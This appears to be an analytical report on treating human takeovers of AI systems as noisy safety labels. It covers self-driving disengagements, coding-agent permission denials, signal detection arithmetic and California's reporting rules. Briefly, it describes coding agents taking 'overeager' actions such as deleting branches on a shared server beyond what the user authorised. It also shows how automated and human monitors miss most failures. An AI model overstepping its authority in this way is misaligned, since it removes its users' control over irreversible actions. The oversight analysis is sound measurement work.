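# Human takeovers as noisy labels for AI safety measurement and training

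## What does a human takeover tell us about an AI system?

Many AI systems are supervised by a person, the overseer, who can step in. Test cars with automated driving carry a safety driver. Coding agents, which are AI systems that run commands on a programmer's computer, ask for permission before they act. Companies that train language models pay people to judge the models' answers. A takeover occurs when the overseer stops, refuses, overrides or corrects the system while it works. Developers and regulators count takeovers to judge how safe a system is, and engineers use them in training as examples of what the system should not have done. Overseers don't reliably step in when the system fails or stay out when it does well, though both practices assume that they do.

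When a car in automated mode closes in on a slowing van and the safety driver brakes, the car's software logs a disengagement, meaning that the automated driving mode has switched off. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns such logs into training data for a driving model that runs on production cars in China. The method uses the six seconds before each takeover as a negative example, and stretches of automated driving in which nobody touched the controls as examples to follow.

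A programmer's refusal can become a label in much the same way. For example, a coding agent might propose a command that would delete files on a shared server, and the programmer clicks "deny". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test set of 52 "overeager" actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, taken from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The company used them to measure how often an automatic checker lets dangerous actions through. It also used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions to measure how often the checker blocks harmless ones, a figure that depends on knowing which of those actions were in fact harmless.

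The third case is a rater who reads a chatbot's answer to a tax question and marks it as wrong. Ren and colleagues mention two standard ways of training on such judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. Under a method like KTO, a rater who lets a wrong answer pass supplies a positive example. The safety driver who fails to notice a drifting car does the same, as does the programmer who approves a bad command without reading it.

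### Four possible outcomes

A failure is a case in which the overseer should have taken over. To identify failures, an analyst needs a reference standard that does not depend on what the overseer did, such as a simulation, an expert review, or a test case planted in advance. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was a failure and whether the overseer took over. The numbers below describe a hypothetical overseer who watches 10,000 cases, of which 100 are failures.

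| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer takes over | 60 justified takeovers | 198 needless takeovers | 258 |
| Overseer does nothing | 40 missed failures | 9,702 cases rightly left alone | 9,742 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures at which the overseer takes over, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-failures that the overseer leaves alone, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. The remaining 2% is the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of takeovers that respond to a failure, here 60 out of 258, or 23%.

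An overseer who takes over in 60% of failures and only 2% of harmless cases can still be wrong in more than three-quarters of takeovers. If a system fails in 100 of 10,000 cases, harmless cases outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so the overseer takes over in 60 failures and 198 harmless cases. Precision, the share of takeovers that occur in real failures, is then 23%. With the same overseer, it rises to 77% for a worse system that fails 1,000 times and drops to about 3% for a better one that fails 10 times. Precision therefore depends on both the overseer and the system, and a single takeover becomes weaker evidence of failure as the system improves.

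An engineer who looks only at takeovers will miss 40 failures, two-fifths of the total. Those 40 are only about 0.4% of the 9,742 cases without a takeover, so inaction can seem much more trustworthy than a takeover. The takeover rate (2.58%) is also higher than the failure rate (1%), so neither is a good estimate of the other.

### What counts as a failure

An analyst must choose a reference standard before calculating any of these figures. A case can count as a failure if harm would have followed, if the user had not authorised the action, or if a better action existed. The same takeover can count as a failure under one of these standards and not under another.

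In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Suppose the user had refused to allow the command. If everyone had finished with those branches, deleting them would have done no harm and the refusal would have been needless. If the user had meant only the copies on their own machine, the agent would have exceeded its authority and the refusal would have been justified. In either case, it would have been better for the agent to ask.

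The standards can also differ in the opposite direction, when a user explicitly orders something destructive and the agent obeys. The review accompanying Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a model to grade sessions on two scales, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A single scale would have grouped agents that overstepped with agents that followed instructions.

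The better-action standard is the most demanding of the three, because almost any action leaves room for improvement. It also requires judging the overseer's own action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and corrected it when they saw fit. The researchers scored each action by how well the task could still go after it. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In the rest, the human's action was no better than what the robot was about to do, although a third action might have been better than both.

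Some takeovers are not meant as a judgment of the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to sort 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. These interruptions are hard to classify because an agent that lacks a fact nobody gave it has failed by some standards but not by others.

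Cars raise the same problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They removed unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. More than six in ten takeovers were therefore unusable as evidence of how the assistance handled ordinary lane keeping and car following. Regulators have had this problem too. California's DMV replaced a reporting rule that covered "precautionary or routine interventions" with one limited to takeovers in response to a defined system failure, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

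A precautionary takeover can be a good decision but a bad label for failure. A safety driver who sees a one-in-ten chance that the car will not stop in time ought to brake. If that estimate is sound, nine out of ten such takeovers will turn out not to have been needed to prevent harm, but the driver will have been right to brake every time. Similarly, if a missed failure is a hundred times as bad as a needless takeover, the invented overseer above is right to accept 198 needless takeovers to catch 60 failures. The overseer has to weigh risks before the outcome is known, whereas a label for failure has to describe what the system did or would have done.

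### The outcome that nobody sees

A takeover also prevents us from seeing some of the evidence needed to judge it. Once the safety driver brakes, the car slows and the van pulls away, so nobody learns whether the software was about to brake by itself.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a guide to evaluating robots and other physical AI systems, proposes reporting this gap as a range. Suppose a team runs *n* trials, of which *k* end in a known bad outcome and *m* others end in a takeover with the outcome unresolved. The share of trials that would have ended badly without the takeovers then lies between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *m*)/*n*. With 500 trials, no known bad outcomes and 12 such takeovers, the range is 0 to 2.4%.

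The range covers only uncertainty about those 12 trials, not the chance that another 500 trials would have gone differently. If the team counts all 12 as bad and the trials are independent, the upper 95% confidence limit for the underlying rate is about 3.9%. The calculation also assumes that every trial without a takeover is known to have ended well, which requires some other way to detect failures that the overseer missed.

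The guide rightly warns against narrowing the range by having a reviewer dismiss some of the 12 takeovers as precautionary. "Precautionary" describes why the human acted, but it does not establish what the machine would have done next, which is the missing fact.

How hard it is to find out what would have happened without the takeover depends on the setting. A chatbot's answer is complete before the rater sees it, so a second reader can check it later. A refused command stays in the log, so an engineer can run it on a copy of the system. For a car on a public road, engineers have to simulate both the software and the other drivers, and the result is only as accurate as that simulation.

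Robotics researchers sometimes avoid having to guess whether a robot would have failed by letting it fail first. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated robot without human help and gathered 629 runs in which it had not completed its task by a fixed cutoff. For the training runs, they then rewound the simulator to around the point where things went wrong, and a human operator took over from there. On real hardware, the best available substitute is a careful record. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend logging the action the robot proposed separately from the action it carried out under human control, and counting a task finished after a correction as assisted even if the robot performed the last part alone.

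### Ability and threshold

Two overseers can watch the same system and produce very different takeover records. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates two reasons for this: overseers can differ in how well they distinguish failures from harmless cases, and in how readily they step in. In this theory, every case gives the overseer some impression of trouble, and the overseer steps in when that impression passes a threshold. Failures give a stronger impression on average, but some look harmless, and some harmless cases look alarming.

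Ability is the distance between the two groups as the overseer perceives them, and its usual symbol is *d′*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that act as overseers, puts it as how far apart flawed and sound work look. (Writers in this field often call *d′* "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the share of failures caught.) If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

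*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the overseer with 60% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, *d′* is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. Holding that ability fixed and moving only the threshold gives the following results for the same 10,000 cases.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Needless takeovers | Missed failures | Precision |
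|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (steps in readily) | 10% | 85% | 990 | 15 | 8% |
| As in the first table | 2% | 60% | 198 | 40 | 23% |
| High (steps in reluctantly) | 0.5% | 39% | 50 | 61 | 44% |

Each row trades one kind of error for the other. The takeover rate falls from almost 11% in the top row to under 1% in the bottom row, even though the AI system and the overseer's ability to read it stay the same. A company that saw this drop would be inclined to credit the software. Only a higher *d′* reduces both errors at once, and that may take better displays as much as better people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems.

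Thresholds differ in practice. In the interviews and comments collected for *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on plain signs such as a robot that had stopped, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw inefficient or failing behaviour. Some of that difference probably reflects ability, since experts notice things that novices do not. A tool's design can also shift the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people using different kinds of AI support had similar overall accuracy, but those who received direct recommendations required less evidence before they decided, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

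The law may also lower the threshold for taking over. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that providers may respond with designs that encourage people to overcorrect. In the table's terms, overcorrection means fewer missed failures and many more needless takeovers in the record.

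### Right about the episode, wrong about the moment

Even a justified takeover may come late, because the system keeps acting while the overseer notices the problem, decides what to do and acts. A label based on the takeover can then correctly identify an episode in which something went wrong but misplace when it happened.

Wang and Zhou measured part of this delay. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the car logged the switch to manual control. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and what happened after the switch matters more. Of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch, 78.5% came closer to a collision in the five seconds after it than in the five seconds before, measured by the time left until impact at current speeds. An analyst who split these recordings at the switch would often assign the most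 dangerous moment to the human, even though the human was resolving a conflict that had begun under automation.

Fixed time windows also introduce errors. Ren and colleagues label the six seconds before a takeover as negative, so a car that drove well until the last second still gets negative labels for five seconds of good driving. If the mistake began eight seconds before the takeover, its first two seconds count as good driving.

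Li and colleagues had an annotator mark each failure as an interval rather than a single moment. The interval was usually 10 to 40 frames long and ran from the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun to a frame by which it had certainly occurred. The annotator could look at the whole recording and didn't have to react in time, but one person did all the marking, so the study doesn't measure how closely a second annotator would have agreed.

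## How do overseers' errors distort a measured failure rate?

A developer with a log of takeovers can work out how often overseers step in, but usually wants to know how often the system fails. One equation links the two. Overseers take over in some failures and also in some harmless cases, so

takeover rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate).

The first product is the share of cases with a justified takeover, and the second is the share with a needless one. For the overseer in the first table, the products are 0.6% and 1.98%, which add up to the takeover rate of 2.58%. Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

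### Why rare failures barely move the takeover rate

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives a more useful form:

takeover rate = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × failure rate.

Even if the system never failed, overseers would take over at the false-alarm rate, which in this example means 200 times in 10,000 cases. The bracketed term, called Youden's *J*, determines how strongly takeovers respond to failures. It is 1 for an overseer who makes no mistakes, 0 for one who steps in equally often whether or not the system is failing, and 0.58 here. If engineers halve the number of failures from 100 to 50, takeovers fall only 11%, from 258 to 229, and a manager who tracks takeovers may conclude that the work achieved little.

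With this overseer, needless takeovers outnumber justified ones when the system fails in fewer than about 3.2% of cases. The takeover rate is higher than the failure rate until the system fails in about 4.8% of cases. Above that point, missed failures outnumber needless takeovers, so the takeover rate is too low.

Computer security researchers have long faced this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. The same arithmetic applies to human overseers. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases and the overseer catches 60% of failures, the overseer can step in on no more than about one in 17,000 harmless cases if at least half of all takeovers are to be justified.

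### Comparing two systems

Suppose a company tests two systems on 10,000 cases each. System A's overseers have the error rates used so far. System B fails twice as often as System A, but its overseers are tired, so they catch only 20% of failures and step in during 0.5% of harmless cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Justified takeovers | 60 | 40 |
| Needless takeovers | 198 | 49 |
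| All takeovers | 258 | 89 |
| Missed failures | 40 | 160 |

B fails twice as often as A, and its overseers miss four times as many failures, yet B looks almost three times safer when judged by takeovers. Even if a team reviewed every takeover and correctly removed the needless ones, A would still have 60 takeovers and B only 40, so the team could still prefer B.

If A's overseers had watched both systems, B would have had 316 takeovers to A's 258. That order is correct, but B would have had only 22% more takeovers despite having twice as many failures. The gap of 58 takeovers is the 100 extra failures multiplied by 0.58, a scaling that Fiedler also derives for model judges. As long as the error rates are the same for both systems and *J* is above zero, the comparison ranks the two systems correctly on average, even if the measured difference is small.

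Fiedler found a case in which judges' errors reversed the ranking of two language models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was right more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. Two other models judged the answers, and their raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. For one judge, *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The same arithmetic applies to human judges.

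A similar *J* for both systems is not enough to make their raw failure rates comparable. In mathematics, the two models performed almost equally well and the judges' *J* values differed much less, yet the raw verdicts still put Gemma about four points behind. One reason is that the same *J* can come from different pairs of error rates. An overseer with 59% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate has a *J* of 0.58, like A's overseers, but would take over in 158 of A's 10,000 cases instead of 258. When failures are rare, a one-percentage-point difference in the false-alarm rate can be as large as the whole failure rate.

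Some analysts report ratios between groups in the hope that the errors will cancel. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They used two language models as judges to find answers that favoured the Chinese government's account of events. Checked against human experts, the judges raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the positive cases. If false alarms are negligible and a judge catches the same share of cases in each group, the missed cases don't change the ratio.

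That condition is hard to meet, and their own results give reason to doubt that it holds. Two judges labelled the same answers. One found such framing 3.2 times as often in models from China as in the others, and the second found it 1.6 times as often, so the difference must come from the judges. The condition fails in the A/B comparison because one group of overseers catches 60% of failures and the other catches 20%.

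### What a falling takeover rate can mean

The same difficulty arises when a company compares a system's current takeover rate with its past rate. Suppose takeovers of System A fall from 258 to 212 in 10,000 cases. The engineers may have improved the system, the overseers may trust it more and want stronger evidence before they step in, or the overseers may have become less attentive. The table gives one example of each explanation. In the "more trust" row, the overseers' ability *d′* is unchanged and only their threshold rises. In the "less attention" row, they look away from about 18% of cases and never take over in those.

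| | Failures | Justified takeovers | Needless takeovers | All takeovers | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 198 | 258 | 40 |
| Better system | 20 | 12 | 200 | 212 | 8 |
| More trust | 100 | 56 | 156 | 212 | 44 |
| Less attention | 100 | 49 | 163 | 212 | 51 |

The last three rows have the same takeover count, although in one the system fails a fifth as often as before and in the other two the overseers miss more failures. A fall below 200 would be more informative. Overseers with a fixed 2% false-alarm rate would take over about 200 times even if the system were perfect, so a lower count would mean that their behavior had changed, whether or not the software had too.

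Checking the takeovers against a reference standard would help show whether a system is better. If the system improved, the share of takeovers that were justified would drop from 23% to about 6%, so a growing share of needless takeovers can be a sign of improvement. Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the overseer.

Telling trust from inattention is harder, because the justified share stays near a quarter in both cases. Planting failures that range from subtle to obvious would help. A trusting overseer, who is watching but has a high threshold for taking over, should miss mainly the subtle failures, while an inattentive one will also miss obvious ones. In a car, a camera that tracks the driver's gaze gives more direct evidence.

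The explanations can also be true at the same time. If a software update removes the most obvious failures, the remaining ones are harder to notice, and sensitivity falls even though the overseers are as careful as before. The company would overestimate the improvement if it assumed sensitivity had stayed the same.

Anthropic reported that human interventions in its employees' Claude Code sessions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that interventions fell at least partly because the system improved, but it doesn't rule out a change in the overseers. The two figures also cover different sets of work, since interventions were averaged over sessions of every difficulty. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks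 succeeded.

Among Claude Code users more widely, Anthropic found that newcomers let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.) The higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent performed worse for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

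### What happens without the overseer

Overseers prevent harm as well as leaving a record, so a supervised system is usually safer than the same system alone. If every takeover succeeds and every missed failure does harm, then

supervised harm rate = failure rate × (1 − sensitivity).

Without the overseer, the harm rate equals the failure rate. Removing the overseer therefore multiplies harm by 2.5 at 60% sensitivity, by 10 at 90%, and by 100 at 99%. Good overseers thus make a supervised safety record a poor guide to how the system would do alone. For example, a system that fails in 3% of cases does harm in 0.3% under overseers with 90% sensitivity, while a system that fails in 1% of cases does harm in 0.4% under overseers with 60% sensitivity. If a company removed the overseers from the first system because of its lower harm rate, that system would do three times as much harm as the second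 would unsupervised.

Both assumptions are too simple for real roads. If one justified takeover in ten comes too late, overseers with 90% sensitivity prevent only 81% of the harm, and removing the overseers raises harm about fivefold. A needless takeover can also cause a crash, for example when a driver brakes unnecessarily and the car behind hits them.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports on 6.1 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis around Phoenix, almost all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 20 contacts with other vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists, however slight. Waymo also simulated what its software would have done after each disengagement, and found 27 further contacts that the operators had prevented. Excluding the one contact that happened with nobody at the wheel, there were 19 contacts with operators and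 there would have been 46 without them, about 2.4 times as many. In two of the 19, the operator had taken over and the contact still happened, but it was less severe than in the simulation.

The operators changed the mix of collision types as well as the number of collisions. Of 16 rear-end collisions, 14 really happened, and in most of those another driver hit the Waymo car from behind. Of 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 happened only in simulation. Anyone reading only the supervised record would have thought the cars' main problem was being hit from behind. The simulation gave other drivers only one response to each situation, so the operators could have prevented more or fewer than 27 contacts.

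A crash count without such simulations covers only the harm that the overseer failed to prevent. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), Tesla launched its robotaxi service with human safety monitors in the cars. The count of 14 crashes doesn't show how many others the monitors prevented. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, raises a related difficulty with comparing Waymo's driverless cars and privately owned Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver is supposed to supervise. The crash rate for those Teslas reflects the combined performance of the car and the driver.

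Koopman also objects to how Tesla decides which crashes to count. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before it, while the US regulator's reporting window is 30 seconds. If a driver took over from a failing system and crashed eight seconds later, Tesla would not count the crash, although a supervised harm rate ought to include unsuccessful takeovers like this.

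### A record with no takeovers

If an overseer watches 1,000 cases and never takes over, the upper 95% confidence limit on the takeover rate is 0.3%. This figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases and assumes that the cases are independent and have the same underlying rate.

The limit on the failure rate is higher than 0.3%, because the overseer may have missed failures. Dividing 0.3% by the overseer's sensitivity gives a limit of 0.5% if the overseer catches 60% of failures. The limit rises to about 2.2% if the sensitivity is 13.6%, a figure from research on how people approve AI agents' actions. A system with a 2.2% failure rate would fail about 22 times in 1,000 cases, and this overseer would catch about three of those failures on average but would have about a 5% chance of catching none. With the same overseer, the company would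 need more than 7,000 cases without a takeover to bring the limit down to 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the overseer never takes over needlessly. This is cautious because a record with no takeovers would be stronger evidence against failures if the overseer sometimes took over needlessly. The calculation also treats the overseer's sensitivity as exactly known. If the sensitivity might be zero, a record with no takeovers sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

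Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a case close to that extreme. A language model, rather than a person, graded test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an overlapping batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%. The 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 55%, because there were so few problems.

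The checker had often detected the trouble. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the checker filed nearly all of these under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The gate didn't use the scores anyway, and could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Sensitivity in the takeover-rate formula therefore has to cover every step from noticing a problem to recording a takeover, because a safety driver who sees the car drift but doesn't take the wheel lowers sensitivity as much as one who doesn't see the drift.

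A change in the gate's flag rate would have been just as misleading. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, every time because the agent had returned no response. In the later set of 220, it failed none. The drop suggests that agents became more responsive, but it doesn't show whether wrong orders became less common.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of zero cannot bound the true defect rate without independent human data. That is right for their gate, because their measurements don't rule out a sensitivity of zero. If a checker's sensitivity were known to be, say, 20%, zero flags would still set a loose upper limit on the defect rate. The gate might do better in normal use, because the test conversations contained more of the complicated situations it handles badly than ordinary customers would produce. The human count of defects is probably also too low.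 When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine.

### Takeovers per mile and per session

All of these calculations start from a number of cases, but many published figures give takeovers per mile, per hour or per session. Specificity can't be calculated from those figures until someone decides what counts as one non-failure.

The choice of what counts as one case can greatly change the result. Suppose a safety driver makes 50 needless takeovers in 1,000 hours, each in a different hour. If each hour is a case and failures are rare, specificity is about 95%. If each ten-second stretch is a case, there are 360,000 cases, and the same behaviour gives a specificity of 99.986%. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) similarly warns that an intrusion detector's error rates depend on whether the analyst counts single packets of network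 data or whole flows of packets.

Medical researchers who monitor patients continuously often don't report specificity. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* instead reports the share of seizures detected and the number of false alarms per 24 hours. *Adaptive Remote Sensing Paradigm for Real-Time Alerting of Convulsive Epileptic Seizures* found that 132 of 189 alarms were real seizures and called the resulting 70% "specificity", although it is precision. Its false alarm rate, 57 in 230 days or about one every four days, is easier to interpret.

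The takeover formula has a version for continuous monitoring too:

takeovers per hour = sensitivity × failures per hour + needless takeovers per hour.

Calculating sensitivity doesn't require counting the cases in which the overseer correctly didn't intervene. An analyst still has to decide when one failure ends and the next begins, and that choice affects sensitivity. For example, a car that drifts for 30 seconds could count as one failure or several.

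The available data often determine the unit of measurement. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably link the separate requests that other companies' agents send to its models. For those agents, it counts single tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, so agents that make many calls weigh more heavily in the results. For cars in the United States, even a rate per mile can be impossible to calculate. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain that the federal crash-reporting order does not require manufacturers to submit the distance their vehicles travelled.

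When a coding agent asks for permission, each request is a natural case to count, because the user approves or denies it. Driving has no such built-in decision, but an analyst could count each encounter in which another road user crosses the car's path, including those in which the safety driver rightly did nothing. A log that records only disengagements omits the encounters in which the driver did nothing.

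## What do disengagements show about the safety of self-driving cars?

California has kept the best-known public record of takeovers in self-driving cars. The state's first testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Testing Rules* (2014). Every company with a testing permit then had to report its disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year. Section 227.50 of the state's motor vehicle rules, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* (California Code of Regulations), required companies to report the type of road, the circumstances, and who or what had switched off the automated mode. They also had to report the miles each car drove in that mode each month.

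The last of these reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dividing the full total by the number of disengagements therefore mixes miles driven with a test driver who could take over and miles driven without one.

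The reports also left out commercial service. The Assembly's paper names only Waymo as running a driverless service under a deployment permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

### What counted as a disengagement

Under section 227.50, switching off the automated mode counted as a disengagement only if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe driving required the test driver to take control immediately. A switch to manual at the end of a shift did not have to be counted.

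When the California DMV abolished disengagement reports, it described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Waymo had read the rule more narrowly. Schwall and colleagues (2020) use "disengagement" for every deactivation but say that California's term covers only certain safety-relevant ones.

The difference matters because companies had to decide which takeovers were "required" for safety. The invented overseer in the first table took over 258 times, and 60 of those takeovers were justified. A cautious company might report all 258, while another might report only the 60 that its engineers judged necessary after a review. The second company would look about four times safer, even with the same car and driver.

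Many disengagements happen because the software switches itself off, not because a person takes over. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews earlier research on the California reports, in which people started about half of a sample of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016 and only a quarter of those in a later sample of California reports. Analysts studying overseers have to separate human-started disengagements from software-started ones, but before 2018 some companies didn't report clearly enough to allow it.

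The later study also sorted disengagements by cause, attributing 35% to the software's planning, 26% to hardware or software faults, 21% to perception and 7% to control of the car. These shares are based on the companies' descriptions. The DMV set no fixed categories, so each group of researchers chose its own.

### The 2026 replacement

On 28 April 2026, California approved new rules that removed disengagement reporting. The DMV's original proposal had kept it, but the industry collectively opposed expanding it and argued that other measures were more closely linked to safety. The department agreed, and said it removed the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

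Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition includes degraded performance. The DMV's adopted text requires monthly reports giving the time, place and cause of each event, starting 120 days after the rules take effect.

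The table applies the old and new wording to five invented events.

| Event | Old section 227.50 | DMV's later description of the old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches to manual at the end of a shift | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Driver brakes as a precaution while the software works normally | Counted only if safety required it | Counted | Not counted |
| Driver takes over after a sensor breaks | Counted | Counted | Counted |
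| Driver takes over because working software misjudges a cyclist | Counted if safety required it | Counted | Unclear |
| Car drifts and the driver doesn't notice | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The new rule should remove many precautionary takeovers. If the company with the invented overseer classified every case correctly, and every failure was a malfunction, it would report 60 takeovers instead of 258. This would improve precision, but the report would still omit the 40 missed failures, leaving the reported number well below the true number of failures.

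The misjudged cyclist is a harder case. No part has broken and the software is running as its engineers built it, so a company could argue that there was no malfunction, but it could also reasonably treat the mistake as degraded performance. The new rule's list of causes includes the actions of other road users, which suggests that the department means more than broken parts. The answer matters a lot because planning and perception together accounted for 56% of disengagements in the study that Song and colleagues cite.

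The company makes that judgement itself, and takeovers it classifies as precautionary do not appear in the new reports. The department can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a system failure. It can also ask about other incidents if it learns of them.

One clause limits the company's discretion by requiring it to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how an event would have ended. The company therefore can't leave out a takeover from a failing system just because its simulator showed no crash.

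Some of the other new measures don't depend on the test driver. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, companies must report when the automated system brakes hard, which means it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). Police officers can also issue a notice when they see a driverless or supervised car break a traffic law. These measures can reveal failures that the driver missed, but they would not reveal that a car failed to brake when it should have, unless an officer was watching or the car hit something.

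### Failures that the driver did not stop

The best-documented missed failure occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

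The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second because the company was worried about false alarms. The driver, whom the Board found to have been distracted by a phone throughout the trip, looked up about a second before the crash and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, which switched off the automated mode.

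The car's log therefore contains a takeover, and someone counting disengagements could mistake it for a failure that the driver caught. A useful reference standard has to account for whether the driver acted in time. The Board also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. Managers could have checked recordings to see how attentive the drivers were, but rarely did.

Drivers can react quickly when the car warns them. In the California reports from 2015 to 2017, test drivers took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to assume control after an alert, according to studies that Song and colleagues review. These times are measured from the alert, so they don't cover failures that the car doesn't detect. An alert can also come too late, as in the Tempe crash, where it sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

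Song and colleagues studied 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself beforehand. Only 24% involved a disengagement. Counting the other 76% as missed failures would be wrong, because 62% of all the crashes were rear-end collisions and in 41% the automated car was standing still. A safety driver stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

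When one of these crashes included a disengagement, the collision was the next event 68% of the time. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out every takeover that ended without one and can't be used to judge how dangerous takeovers are. An earlier study that started from disengagements found that one in 178 ended in a crash between 2014 and 2017. But we can't tell from that figure how many of those crashes the takeover caused and how many it came too late to prevent.

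### Waymo's replay of its disengagements

Waymo's simulations of its Phoenix test drives, whose results came up earlier, were an attempt to find out which takeovers had prevented a crash. Simulation is one of several possible reference standards, and the procedure that Schwall and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Engineers start a simulation from the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. They feed in the recorded sensor data and run the same version of the software that the car was using at the time.
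2. They compare the simulated path of the car with the recorded paths of everyone else. If the paths never overlap, the case counts as no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve in response to the simulated car.
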